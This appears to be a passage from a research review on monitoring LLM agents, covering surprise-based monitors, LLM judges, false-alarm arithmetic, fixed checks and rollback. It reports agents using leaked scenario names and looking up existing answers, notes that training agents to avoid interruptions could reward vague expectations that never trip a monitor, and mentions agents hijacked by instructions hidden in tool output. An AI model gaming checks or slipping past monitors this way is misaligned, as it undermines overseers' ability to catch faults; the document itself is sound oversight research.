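A game program can simply predict the next screen. As *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* points out, a language-model agent has no such obvious target and must decide what is worth predicting. That decision also determines which changes a monitor can detect. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's order and correctly expects a record saying that it has shipped:

| What the tool returns | Exact text | Summary: "this customer's order has shipped" | Field names and types only |
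|---|---|---|---|
| The expected record with a new timestamp | Mismatch | Match | Match |
| The "status" field renamed "state" | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |
| Another customer's order | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| The right order with a wrong delivery date | Mismatch | Match | Match |

If an agent predicts the exact text it will see after an action, the check flags every difference, including ones that don't matter. Montgomery and colleagues' terminal model got nearly a third of its exact predictions wrong on familiar kinds of task. If the agent predicts a summary instead, the check misses changes to anything the summary leaves out.

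*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) applies the structural approach to tool returns in τ²-bench by replacing each value with its type. John Doe's record, for example, becomes a record with a "full_name" field containing text. This stops the model from memorising the shop's database. A monitor that did the same would flag missing fields without flagging new customers, but it would miss every false order status in Xu and colleagues' experiment, because a false status has the same structure as a true one.

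Leaving out values would probably remove many false alarms, because models get values wrong more often than anything else. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models predicted the results of actions in 1,632 deliberately difficult cases, including code, office tools and games. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% right. Across all models, 53% of wrong answers contained at least one wrong value, while in 23% the only errors were missing or added fields.

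Predicting a few important values may be a better compromise. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot agent lists the facts that should hold after each action, such as that two blocks it has glued together are still attached. If one block rises without the other, the robot stops and reconsiders its assumption about the glue. Similarly, an agent issuing a refund could write down the order number, amount and card it expects, but not the time. This would catch a refund to the wrong card, although only after the refund had gone through.

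Forecasting further ahead may help an agent more than predicting only the next observation. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecasts as advice before it acted. Forecasts of the next observation raised its success rate in ScienceWorld from 54.6% to 58.5%, and forecasts up to the next subgoal raised it to 66.7%. As a warning signal, however, a subgoal forecast has the same drawback as AdaPlanner's assertions, because it cannot be checked until the subgoal is due.

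### How far to trust the comparison

Comparing structured tool returns by embedding similarity is risky because a missing field may barely change the vector. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* therefore scores tool returns with ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order. Agents trained with ROUGE-L for tool returns succeeded on 38.8% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 34.7% when embeddings scored everything and 31.9% without the training.

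Negation is another weak point. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that embedding similarity mainly reflects topic and largely ignores negation. "Order 4417 was cancelled" and "Order 4417 was not cancelled" might therefore count as a match. EOCV's embedding model may well share this weakness, since *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrained that model to handle negation better. The oven's reply was easier to catch because its wording was very different from the expectation.

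A language model can judge meaning more flexibly, but it may accept predictions that contain almost no information. In one ALFWorld example from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, an agent about to go to a countertop predicted that the next observation would describe the countertop's contents or anything special about it. The actual observation listed an apple, bread, two knives and other objects. The judge, Qwen3-235B, gave the prediction full marks, although its instructions required a prediction to include all the important information.

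Such mistakes matter a great deal if an agent trains on the judge's scores. The table shows how often agents succeeded at their tasks after learning to predict observations, for each method of scoring their predictions.

| Task success (%) | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction training | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Embeddings, plus ROUGE-L for tool returns | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Judge, all or nothing | 14.5 | 31.3 |
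| Judge, partial credit | 3.6 | 33.7 |

Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes, so the judge's errors do more harm in training than in an ordinary check. EOCV doesn't train its agents, so they have no incentive of this kind to write vague expectations. They would have one if a developer later trained them to finish tasks with as few interruptions as possible, because a vague expectation almost never fails. A monitor built on vague expectations would almost never raise an alarm.

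The automatic scores were also higher than human ratings. After training, 76.2% of predictions on ALFWorld and 73.8% on τ²-bench were correct according to the automatic scores. Human raters, who didn't know which model had made each prediction, accepted 67.0% and 61.0% of a smaller sample, because they required everything the agent needed for its next decision. A monitor using the automatic scores would presumably miss some mismatches that affect that decision.

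Judges can also be too strict. Saban and colleagues first use exact rules to compare values, order and error types, and send only the cases these rules can't settle to a language model. On 130 borderline cases, their judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, agreed with the reference decision 79.2% of the time. When the same model audited the benchmark's correct answers, it marked down nine that all six human raters had given full marks for consistency. In five of the nine, it had recalculated a sum, count or code and got a different result from the software. In the other four, it expected behaviour that the environment didn't show. A monitor with this judge could raise an alarm because the judge's own prediction was wrong, even if the agent's was correct.

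Judges that rank models similarly may still need different alarm thresholds. In *WebWorld* (2026), two judges ranked models that predict web pages in much the same order, but one gave GPT-4o's predictions 59.5 for factual accuracy and the other gave them 51.6. A monitor set to fire below 55 would fire on the second score but not the first, so replacing the judge means measuring the normal mismatch rate again.

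## A surprise monitor running over whole agent episodes

A working monitor must follow an agent through a whole run and raise an alarm in time, without repeatedly interrupting runs that are going well. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Sunny Dubey builds such a monitor and tests it on 2,823 runs. The monitor learns only from healthy runs, so developers don't have to collect failures first. It scores a step in about 200 microseconds, far less time than a language model would need to read one.

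### From prediction errors to an alarm

The basic version describes each step with 43 numbers in three channels. The text channel has 32 numbers, computed from the three-character sequences in the agent's output and the tool's return. Four more summarise how improbable the agent's own words were. The remaining seven describe the action, including its type, how long it took and whether it produced an error.

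For each channel, a small predictor called an echo-state network forecasts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Its internal connections are random and fixed, and only its final layer is trained. Training takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for an ordinary recurrent network. The monitor divides each prediction error by its usual size in healthy runs, squares the result and takes the largest value in the channel. The channel's surprise at that step is the average of this value over several such networks.

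The monitor keeps a CUSUM total of the surprise in each of three channels and raises an alarm when the largest total passes a threshold. Keeping the channels separate avoids the averaging that hid the model car's slipping wheels. If the errors for all four word-probability numbers tripled, their average squared error would be nine times normal, but the average over all 43 numbers would be only (4 × 9 + 39 × 1) / 43 = 1.7 times normal. In simulated tests, keeping separate totals mattered more than the choice of predictor, since an ordinary recurrent network with the same separate totals beat the echo-state network.

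The predictor isn't given the agent's next action, so it forecasts the action and the result together. This means it is not quite a world model, and a high score can mean either that the agent did something odd or that the tool returned something odd.

### Faults in the agent's behaviour and in the data

The runs come from three small open models (two versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B) and from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper says in one place that all the runs used real tools and in another that 770 did. In most of the tests, software injected a fault partway through the run, so we know when the fault began. The table gives the range of detection rates across nine sets of runs, some of which did not include every fault.

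| Injected fault | Runs in which the monitor caught it |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100% (at least 55% in seven of nine sets) |
| Agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor is much better at detecting changes in what the agent does than changes in what it reads. This is probably because the text channel counts character sequences and can't measure their meaning, so a wrong document in ordinary English looks much like the right one. The monitor also missed slow goal changes, because each step remained easy to predict from the last.

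Dubey then added nine features aimed at content, such as whether a returned result resembles the query and whether it is valid JSON, a common data format. Detection of content faults rose from 27% to 58% over 313 runs, and detection of behavioural faults rose from 74% to 79%. The gain is large, but the features were built for exactly these faults, and a well-formed wrong number still goes undetected.

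The running total helps more when a run continues longer after a fault. In 1,002 runs with injected faults, the monitor caught more faults than a memoryless detector that only measures how far each step lies from healthy ones. Its advantage was 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained after the fault, 14 points with four to eight steps, and 40 points with nine or more. In two sets of short runs, the memoryless detector had the higher AUROC.

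Many failures don't leave that much time. Dubey also tried the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a set of runs released with *AgentForesight* (2026), where 61% of failures ended within three steps of the error and only 7% left nine steps or more. The AUROC was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures, no better than random alarms. The auditor in *AgentForesight*, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to read every step, flagged 2.4% of safe runs and identified the faulty step in 59.5% of unsafe ones. It takes far more compute to run, and the training was essential, since language models without it flagged between 43% and 98% of safe runs in the same role.

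Removing the channel for the agent's own word probabilities changed the AUROC of Dubey's monitor by 0.000 in the four sets of runs that had it. That fits the earlier argument that a model's own words can't reveal errors in its forecasts. It also means the monitor works with commercial models whose word probabilities aren't available. The result doesn't apply to the surprisal of tool returns, which the monitor never computed.

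### The same tools with a different model

Dubey fitted the monitor on healthy runs by Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to runs by Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and plan for injecting faults. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of Llama's healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing. When refitted on healthy Llama runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.885, so the Llama runs were not unusually hard to monitor.

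The monitor had detected a real but harmless difference between the two models. It correctly flagged most of those healthy runs as unfamiliar but was useless as a warning of failure, as had also happened with robots. The agent had changed while the environment stayed the same. Montgomery and colleagues' terminal predictor also got worse because the agent had changed, but in that case the new agent was only a later version of the same one.

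A higher threshold would not have fixed the monitor, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The running total may have made the monitor worse. Suppose the monitor subtracts an allowance of 0.5 from each step's score and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 4. If the new model's ordinary steps score 1.5 instead of 0, the total grows by 1 per step and passes the threshold at the fifth step of every run. After that, the total mostly measures how long the run has lasted.

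Refitting takes seconds of computing, but it needs at least 15 healthy runs collected with the same tools, response times and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words). After a real change in the environment, someone would have to notice it, let the agent work without a reliable monitor, and decide which runs were healthy. Refitting also makes the new environment count as normal, so the warning would stop whether or not the agent had learned to cope.

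Detectors trained on labelled failures have similar trouble. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied agents that follow an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's output. Detectors trained on one benchmark scored AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on another, although one of the same designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark. When fewer than about half of the tool calls went to tools seen in training, the ranking of the detectors reversed, because unseen tools activated inputs that training had never adjusted. A developer who picks a monitor by its score on familiar tools could therefore pick the worse one for unfamiliar tools. Hiding some tool names during training largely removed the reversal.

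A monitor's accuracy can also depend on who the agent is talking to. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) scored customer-service runs by how far their text was from the text of successful runs. This score's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a local open model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated customer. The AUROC of a score based on the agent's internal activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810, but a company using a commercial model usually can't read its activations.

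*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 successful runs to train a model of how an agent's internal state normally develops. It then uses departures from that path to find the faulty steps in runs known to have failed. The model treats unfamiliarity as noise, with a gate that damps unusual inputs so that runs from a new domain don't disrupt it. A monitor for unfamiliar environments would use those inputs as its signal.

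### Failures that nobody injected

Natural failures look different from injected faults. Dubey collected 30 runs at a high temperature without injecting anything, and 11 failed. The agent stopped early in seven of these, made up a count in three, and in one mixed in material that its search results didn't support. The monitor caught one of the three made-up counts. Its AUROC over the whole set was between 0.31 and 0.42, so failed runs tended to look more normal than successful ones. This may be because the running total has less time to grow when a run stops early.

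A five-line program that checks whether the last step is empty or a bare tool call caught all seven early stops and raised no false alarms. Eleven failures are too few for firm conclusions, and a planned follow-up produced only two fabrications in 55 runs, short of the ten the plan required. In the follow-up, the monitor also flagged 36% of healthy runs, even though it had been fitted on runs at the same temperature.

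Naagarajan and Streif have more data on quiet failures. Of 596 failed customer-service runs, only 66 contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent left the task unfinished, so there was no single wrong move for a monitor to detect. Predicting failure from the number of steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.551 for text distance and 0.787 for internal activations. On failures without any tool error, the AUROC for activations was only 0.624. A surprise monitor should at least beat a step counter. The counter needs separate settings for each kind of task, because failing runs were longer than successful ones with airline customers and slightly shorter with retail customers.

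### Fixed checks as a baseline

Dubey also compared the monitor with simple programs that need no training. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. Another checks whether the agent made every call the task requires.

| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recomputing the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
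| Recomputing the total and checking required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which biases the results in their favour. On 120 new runs with the checks unchanged, recomputing the total caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Because sums don't depend on the model, the checks also worked on Llama without adjustment, catching all 110 failures and flagging none of the 10 healthy runs.

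The checks cover only what someone thought to write down. These tasks have a total to recompute and a known list of required calls, but a request to find a customer a suitable flight may have neither. For such tasks, a surprise monitor could still detect a loop or a sudden change of goal.

A third check tests whether each return has one of the shapes its tool can produce. This very simple forecast worked well on returns, where the learned predictor was weak. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with corrupted context, nearly always within one step of the fault. It also caught 44% of loops but no other type of fault. Like any forecast of structure alone, it would accept a false order status that has a valid shape.

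### How many alarms are real

If a monitor fires on 1% of normal steps, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 independent steps is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39%

To keep that chance at 5%, the false-alarm rate per step has to be about 0.1%. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, allowing false alarms on 1% of clean 120-token documents requires a rate of about 0.01% per token.

Dubey and *PrefixGuard* avoid this conversion by setting the threshold on whole runs. They record the highest score in each healthy run and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. For web tasks, *PrefixGuard* calibrated on 136 successful runs with a 10% limit on false alarms. This puts the threshold just above the 124th-lowest maximum, so 12 of those runs would have triggered it. On new runs, the average false-alarm rates were 7% to 9% for web tasks but 11% to 13% for customer service. The limit holds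 only on average over possible calibration sets, so any one monitor can exceed it.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that limits the chance of a false alarm however long a run lasts. It tracks how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. If the score distributions for both kinds of run are known exactly, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 in a successful run. But estimating the ratio requires examples of failed runs, which a monitor for unseen environments won't have.

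Even a low false-alarm rate per run can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar runs are rare. Suppose 2% of runs are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 60% of those and flags 5% of the others. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.197

or about one in five. In 1,000 runs, that is 12 real alarms and 49 false ones. With the surprise monitor's rates from the comparison above, 54% and 17%, only about 6% of alarms would be real. Abbasi and colleagues measured the same effect in a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. In the 11 earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test runs, which makes alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be in service.

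The fixed checks may also produce mostly false alarms. A check with no false alarms in 63 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.6% at 95% confidence, and at that rate only about one alarm in five would be real. The shape check had none in 1,825, which limits its rate to about 0.2%. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports that a detector trained on normal runs caught 86% and 92% of the cases in two outside collections. Those collections contained no normal runs, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

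This calculation treats each run separately, so it understates how well an operator can detect a changed tool. The change affects every later run that uses the tool, so the operator can watch the share of runs that raise alarms. Suppose, as before, that 5% of runs raise alarms in normal conditions and 60% do after the change. If the runs are independent, five or more alarms in 20 runs would occur 0.3% of the time in normal conditions and more than 99.9% of the time after the change. The alarms on healthy Llama runs suggest that the same rule would also fire when a company switches its agent to a new model, but then the operator would already know the cause.

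### Learning from outcomes and recorded runs

*PrefixGuard* turns each step of a run into a record of the action, the tool and the result, and a recurrent network uses these records to estimate the risk that the run will fail. The network trains on thousands of runs labelled only as successes or failures. The paper also tests DeepLog, an older surprise monitor that learns only from successful runs and scores how improbable each next event is. The table compares these two with PPM-LSTM, which learns from outcomes but, like DeepLog, reduces each step to an event code. The first figure in each cell is the share of failed runs caught. The second is how much of the run remained at the alarm, averaged over all failed runs with misses counted as zero.

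| Benchmark | DeepLog (surprise) | PPM-LSTM (outcomes) | *PrefixGuard* (outcomes, full records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web tasks) | 18% / 5% | 35% / 12% | 66% / 40% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 56% / 8% | 75% / 16% | 88% / 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 28% / 8% | 90% / 12% | 70% / 56% |
| TerminalBench (terminal tasks) | 21% / 5% | 99% / 13% | 88% / 62% |

All three methods raised false alarms on 7% to 13% of successful runs. Learning from outcomes caught more failures than surprise on every benchmark, and reading the full records made the alarms come much earlier. Surprise is therefore a poor substitute for labelled examples when predicting ordinary failures. But every test task also appeared in the training data, and performance on new tasks and new agents remains unmeasured, according to the paper. These results do not show that the risk estimate would rise in an unfamiliar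 environment.

The same paper checked 265 successful retail runs against five of the shop's rules and found violations in 21 of them, such as changing an order whose status no longer allowed it. A monitor trained on successful runs like these would treat such violations as normal.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts danger from recorded runs and a definition of what is unsafe. For a household agent, an expert might list yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and specify that leaving the stove on too long is unsafe. Software counts how often each combination of facts follows another in 30 recorded runs. It uses these counts to calculate the chance that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

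Without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed its task in 59%. Stopping it whenever the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe behaviour to 3%, but also cut completion to 10%. Warning the agent and letting it replan instead cut unsafe behaviour to 14% and completion to 48%, which is a much better trade-off. The threshold needs careful testing, because in a self-driving simulator the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

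This monitor measures danger, not surprise. It would calculate the same risk for a new stove that heated twice as fast, because the same yes-or-no facts would apply. Its counts of state changes could also supply a surprise score, although Wang, Poskitt and colleagues don't use them that way. In their example, the stove turns on in 31 of 184 steps from one state, a surprisal of about 2.6 bits. Their method adds one to the count of every permitted change, so with four permitted changes, one that had never occurred would have a probability of 1/188 and a surprisal of 7.6 bits.

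### Rolling back and trying again

An alarm is useful only if someone or something can act on it. Dubey took 55 wrong runs that the fixed checks had flagged, returned each to its last fact-gathering step, and let the agent continue from there with different kinds of help.

| What the agent received | Wrong runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
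| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The failed check and the values involved | 36% |
| Only the name of the failed check | 45% |

After correction for the number of comparisons, only the last method was clearly better than a plain retry. It raised success over all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and spoiled no correct answers, because the checks hadn't flagged any. A surprise alarm can report which channel was most surprising but not which check failed, so its recovery rate would probably lie between that of a plain retry and that of a general instruction to check. It would also cause some correct runs to be redone.

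In a separate test of 25 live runs, surprise alarms did trigger the retries. The retries fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had changed its goal, but none of the runs with other faults. When the tool itself was broken, the agent fetched the same broken result again. The alarm was still useful because it ended loops after 10 steps instead of 30. Retrying is also unlikely to help much in an unfamiliar environment, because a tool that has permanently changed will behave the same way on the second attempt. Rolling back the conversation also doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund.

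Intervening can even do harm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which acting on the warnings of a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could lower the success rate.

Alternatively, an alarm can hand the task to a stronger model, as *CURA* (2026) does for a computer-using agent. The alarm fired on 38 of 70 reruns, and the handovers recovered 23 failures, as many as using the stronger model every time. That saves nearly half the expensive calls, but a stronger model may be just as unfamiliar with a new tool.

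## Whether agents act on what surprises them

If agents reliably acted on unexpected observations, developers could rely on them for warnings instead of a separate monitor. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by putting the complete solution to each task, which should be hard to ignore, into the agent's environment. They counted how often the agent found the solution and how often it used it. They were testing for environmental curiosity, their term for an agent's ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant.

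### Solutions left in plain sight

The experiment used three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench and in SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in software projects, the researchers added a file called solution.sh to the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents run errands in simulated email, calendar and payment apps, they added a command. The help text, which the agent was told to read first, stated that this command "returns the complete solution to this task".

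A run counted as a discovery if the file or command appeared in anything the agent read. It counted as use if the agent then opened or ran the file, or called the command. Each agent attempted every task ten times.

| Runs in which the agent saw / used the solution (%) | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 / 37 | 98 / 17 | 98 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 79 / 50 | 53 / 6 | 100 / 0.3 |
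| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 80 / 50 | 94 / 15 | 91 / 6 |

In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b copied the list of available apps, including "solution", into its reasoning, then read the help page for the phone app. Its success rate on AppWorld rose only from 40.5% to 43.1% when it could get the answer with one command.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. That holds for SWE-Bench and AppWorld but not entirely for Terminal-Bench, where GLM-4.7 used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which it saw it, and gpt-oss-120b in 46%.

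### Reasoning, tools, prompts and training

More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use the solution on two of the benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench runs where the model saw the solution, it used it 18% of the time with low reasoning effort, 37% with medium and 46% with high. On SWE-Bench, the share of all runs in which it used the solution rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On AppWorld, that share stayed near zero at every level of effort.

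Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, the researchers gave agents a file editor as well as the command line. In one version of the software around gpt-oss-120b, this cut use of the solution from 16.0% to 8.4%, and in another from 17.4% to 11.3%. They suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing before it has looked around. But in the first version, the editor also raised success on the unmodified benchmark from 5.8% to 50.8%, so the agent needed help much less.

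Prompts made a moderate difference. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs with a basic prompt, 29% when told to explore first and 37% (the figure in the table) when told to investigate every file it discovered. Even with that last prompt, the agent left the solution unopened in more than half of the runs in which it saw it, which looks like a failure to follow instructions as much as a lack of curiosity.

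Narrow training also seems to make agents less likely to use the planted solution, though the evidence is mixed. On AppWorld, a version of Command A Reasoning trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of tasks and used the planted solution in 3.7% of runs. The version trained on a broader set of terminal tasks solved 34.5% and used the solution in 6.3%. Over ten attempts, the broadly trained version solved slightly more tasks at least once. On SWE-Bench, however, the version trained on matching tasks used the solution more often than the terminal version (21.5% against 14.8%). These comparisons are all between fine-tuned models, so they don't show that fine-tuning removed curiosity the model had before.

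The choice of training runs may have contributed. For each task, the researchers kept only the shortest successful run of five, which favours agents that don't look around. They also tried three ways of training curiosity directly, such as removing files partway through a run and putting them back, but none raised use.

### Could using the solution look like cheating?

An agent might leave a file called solution.sh alone because opening it looks like cheating. Engländer and colleagues address a related objection, that agents might suspect a trap. For runs in which an agent saw the solution but never used it, they had GLM-4.7 classify the agent's reasoning over the next three turns. GLM-4.7 classified none of these runs as showing suspicion. In 0.2% to 4.9% of them, the agent stated that it preferred its own approach. The classification had no separate category for agents that thought using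 the solution was dishonest, and those would presumably have counted as preferring their own approach.

Most often, the agents didn't mention the solution in their reasoning. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, which mentioned it without following up in 45% of these runs and didn't mention it in 50%.

An agent's written reasoning can leave out why it did something, so a test with a different file name is better evidence. When the solution was in a file called README.md, a name that would not make opening it seem like cheating, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of runs, compared with 37.1% for solution.sh. The name "solution" therefore did not deter the agent on Terminal-Bench. Restraint is harder to rule out on AppWorld, where the help text described the command as giving the answer and agents used it least.

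All of these models date from 2025, and newer agents do use some clues that nobody meant them to find. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in games, the software accidentally revealed the internal names of some scenarios. Thirteen models repeated the leaked names in their final reports, at rates from 20% for Grok-4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1. Survival in the affected trials was 9 to 28 points higher with the name than without it. One agent worked out from the name alone that the environment would change between the first and second stages. A general reluctance to cheat also seems uncommon. In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), nearly all the models tested looked for an existing answer to hard programming tasks, though Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

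A planted solution is also an unusual kind of surprise. Nobody measured its surprisal, and a file called solution.sh may be no less probable than any other file. It offers the agent an opportunity, whereas a changed tool signals trouble, and agents may react differently to the two. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that agents do notice most explicit errors.

### How people and models react to rare outcomes

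In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) measured reactions to events that really were improbable. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people each made 100 choices between two options and saw the results of both after every choice. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B lost 1 point 90% of the time and gained 10 points otherwise. For someone who knew the odds, the gain would have a surprisal of 3.3 bits and the loss 0.15 bits.

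People who had just chosen B and won 10 points switched to A 67% of the time, compared with 48% after an ordinary loss. A surprise made them more likely to switch even when it was good. The models also reacted strongly to the win, but they chose B again, and the reaction had almost vanished one round later. Between 78% and 91% of the models' choices were for the option that had just given more points, compared with 67% of people's choices.

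Switching after a win does not help in this task, because the rounds are independent and B is slightly better on average. It makes more sense when the odds can change, because a rare result may be the first sign that they have. An agent that only follows the latest result would treat that rare result like any other. Both models are from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, so current agents that reason before acting may behave differently.

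### Agents that override a world model

An agent may also need more than surprise, such as a forecast of what its next action will do. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained world models to predict the next screen on an Android phone. Their agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, proposed an action, read a full description of the predicted screen, and could then revise the action. It corrected only 14.66% of its wrong actions.

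They attribute this to overconfidence. The average entropy of the agent's action choices was 0.15 on this benchmark, compared with 0.34 on a test of calling software tools. A confident agent tended to keep its action even when the forecast clearly showed the mistake. Asking it to reconsider only when its entropy was high, at about one step in eight, raised the share of correct steps from 57.1% to 61.3% and cut token use by nearly half. Reconsidering at every step with image forecasts did slightly better than this.

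Sometimes an agent is right to override the advice. In a different software framework, the same model completed 57.2% of tasks on its own, but between 51.1% and 55.2% when a judge used the world model's forecasts to choose among the agent's proposed actions, partly because the forecasts were sometimes wrong.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an accurate simulator, a copy of the environment where an agent could try any move before acting. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of cases, and its average success rate went from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every case, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and only two improved, by one or two percentage points.

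Forcing agents to simulate before every action lowered average success on every task. Some agents kept simulating without making progress, while others discounted the simulator's results and became more confident in their first idea. Accurate information about an action's effects is therefore not enough if the agent can't decide when to ask for it or how to use it.

### Surprise inside the model

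Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that models may not react to surprise because they have no expectations about outcomes. Experiments on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, contradict this explanation, at least for text. Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped the activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-70B by how surprising the latest token had been, then averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve from low surprise to high. Grouping by the entropy of the next prediction gave a similar curve.

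A quantity can be present in a model's activations without the model using it. To test for influence, Asvin G. and Lindsey used steering, which here meant pushing the activations towards one of the averages and measuring how the output changed. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, which is the evidence for the causal effect mentioned earlier. Steering along the entropy curve over a range of 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in a chat and 0.06 nats on web text, so the model's internal record of entropy had little influence on the entropy itself.

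They also measured this effect without steering, by adding more or less probable tokens to the same text. If H is the entropy before a token, S is the token's surprisal and H′ is the entropy after it, then roughly

(H′ − H) / H = a (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar in every condition. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where the model's entropy fell after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Only a clearly more surprising token would raise the entropy.

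An agent could become less sure how to word its next command and still issue the same one, without changing its plan.

A monitor built from such a probe could fail on tool returns if the probe was fitted to the agent's own words, because the curves for the model's own replies lay almost at right angles to the curves for text it hadn't written. Asking the agent whether something is wrong may not reveal its internal surprise either. In one experiment, the model had to judge whether researchers had written the opening of its answer. The researchers could reverse its judgement by replacing the information it had stored about the user's question. The part of this change that lay along the surprise and entropy curves had no effect alone, and the rest reproduced the whole effect, so the judgement did not depend on the internal record of surprise, at least for this question. None of these experiments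 involved agents with tools.

### What an alarm could set off

If developers can't count on the agent to react, they have to decide what should happen when a monitor raises a warning, and they have roughly four options.

| Response | What it can establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | Whether the fault was temporary | One more call, which is safe only if the call changes nothing |
| Test the tool safely | Whether the tool still does what it used to do | Someone must prepare the tests and keep them up to date |
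| Ask a person | Whether the change is intended and the action is right | Delay, and time spent on false alarms |
| Stop | Nothing, but it prevents further damage | An unfinished task |

Checking again takes little effort and works well for random faults. If 15% of calls time out independently, three timeouts in a row happen by chance only 0.3% of the time, so by then the agent should suspect another cause. To catch a permanent change, the monitor could look up an old order whose correct record it already has. Software should probably run a fixed test like this rather than leave the testing to the agent, given what happened when Qian and colleagues offered agents a simulator.

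Asking a person about each alarm takes more time than it may seem. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, a monitor raised 12 real alarms and 49 false ones. At five minutes each, a person would spend about five hours on them, four of those on false alarms. Stopping the agent takes nobody's time at first, but it can leave a task unfinished. For example, if an agent stops after cancelling a customer's order but before placing the replacement, the customer is left without either order.

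Any response that interrupts the agent can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) shows that intervening raises the success rate only when

p > d / (r + d)

where p is the share of runs that would otherwise fail, r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it spoils. If it rescues 30% and spoils 20%, it helps only an agent that fails more than 40% of the time. For an agent that fails 20% of the time, it would lower the success rate by 10 points. Even with perfect prediction of which runs will fail, the paper puts the gain at only 4 to 8 points.

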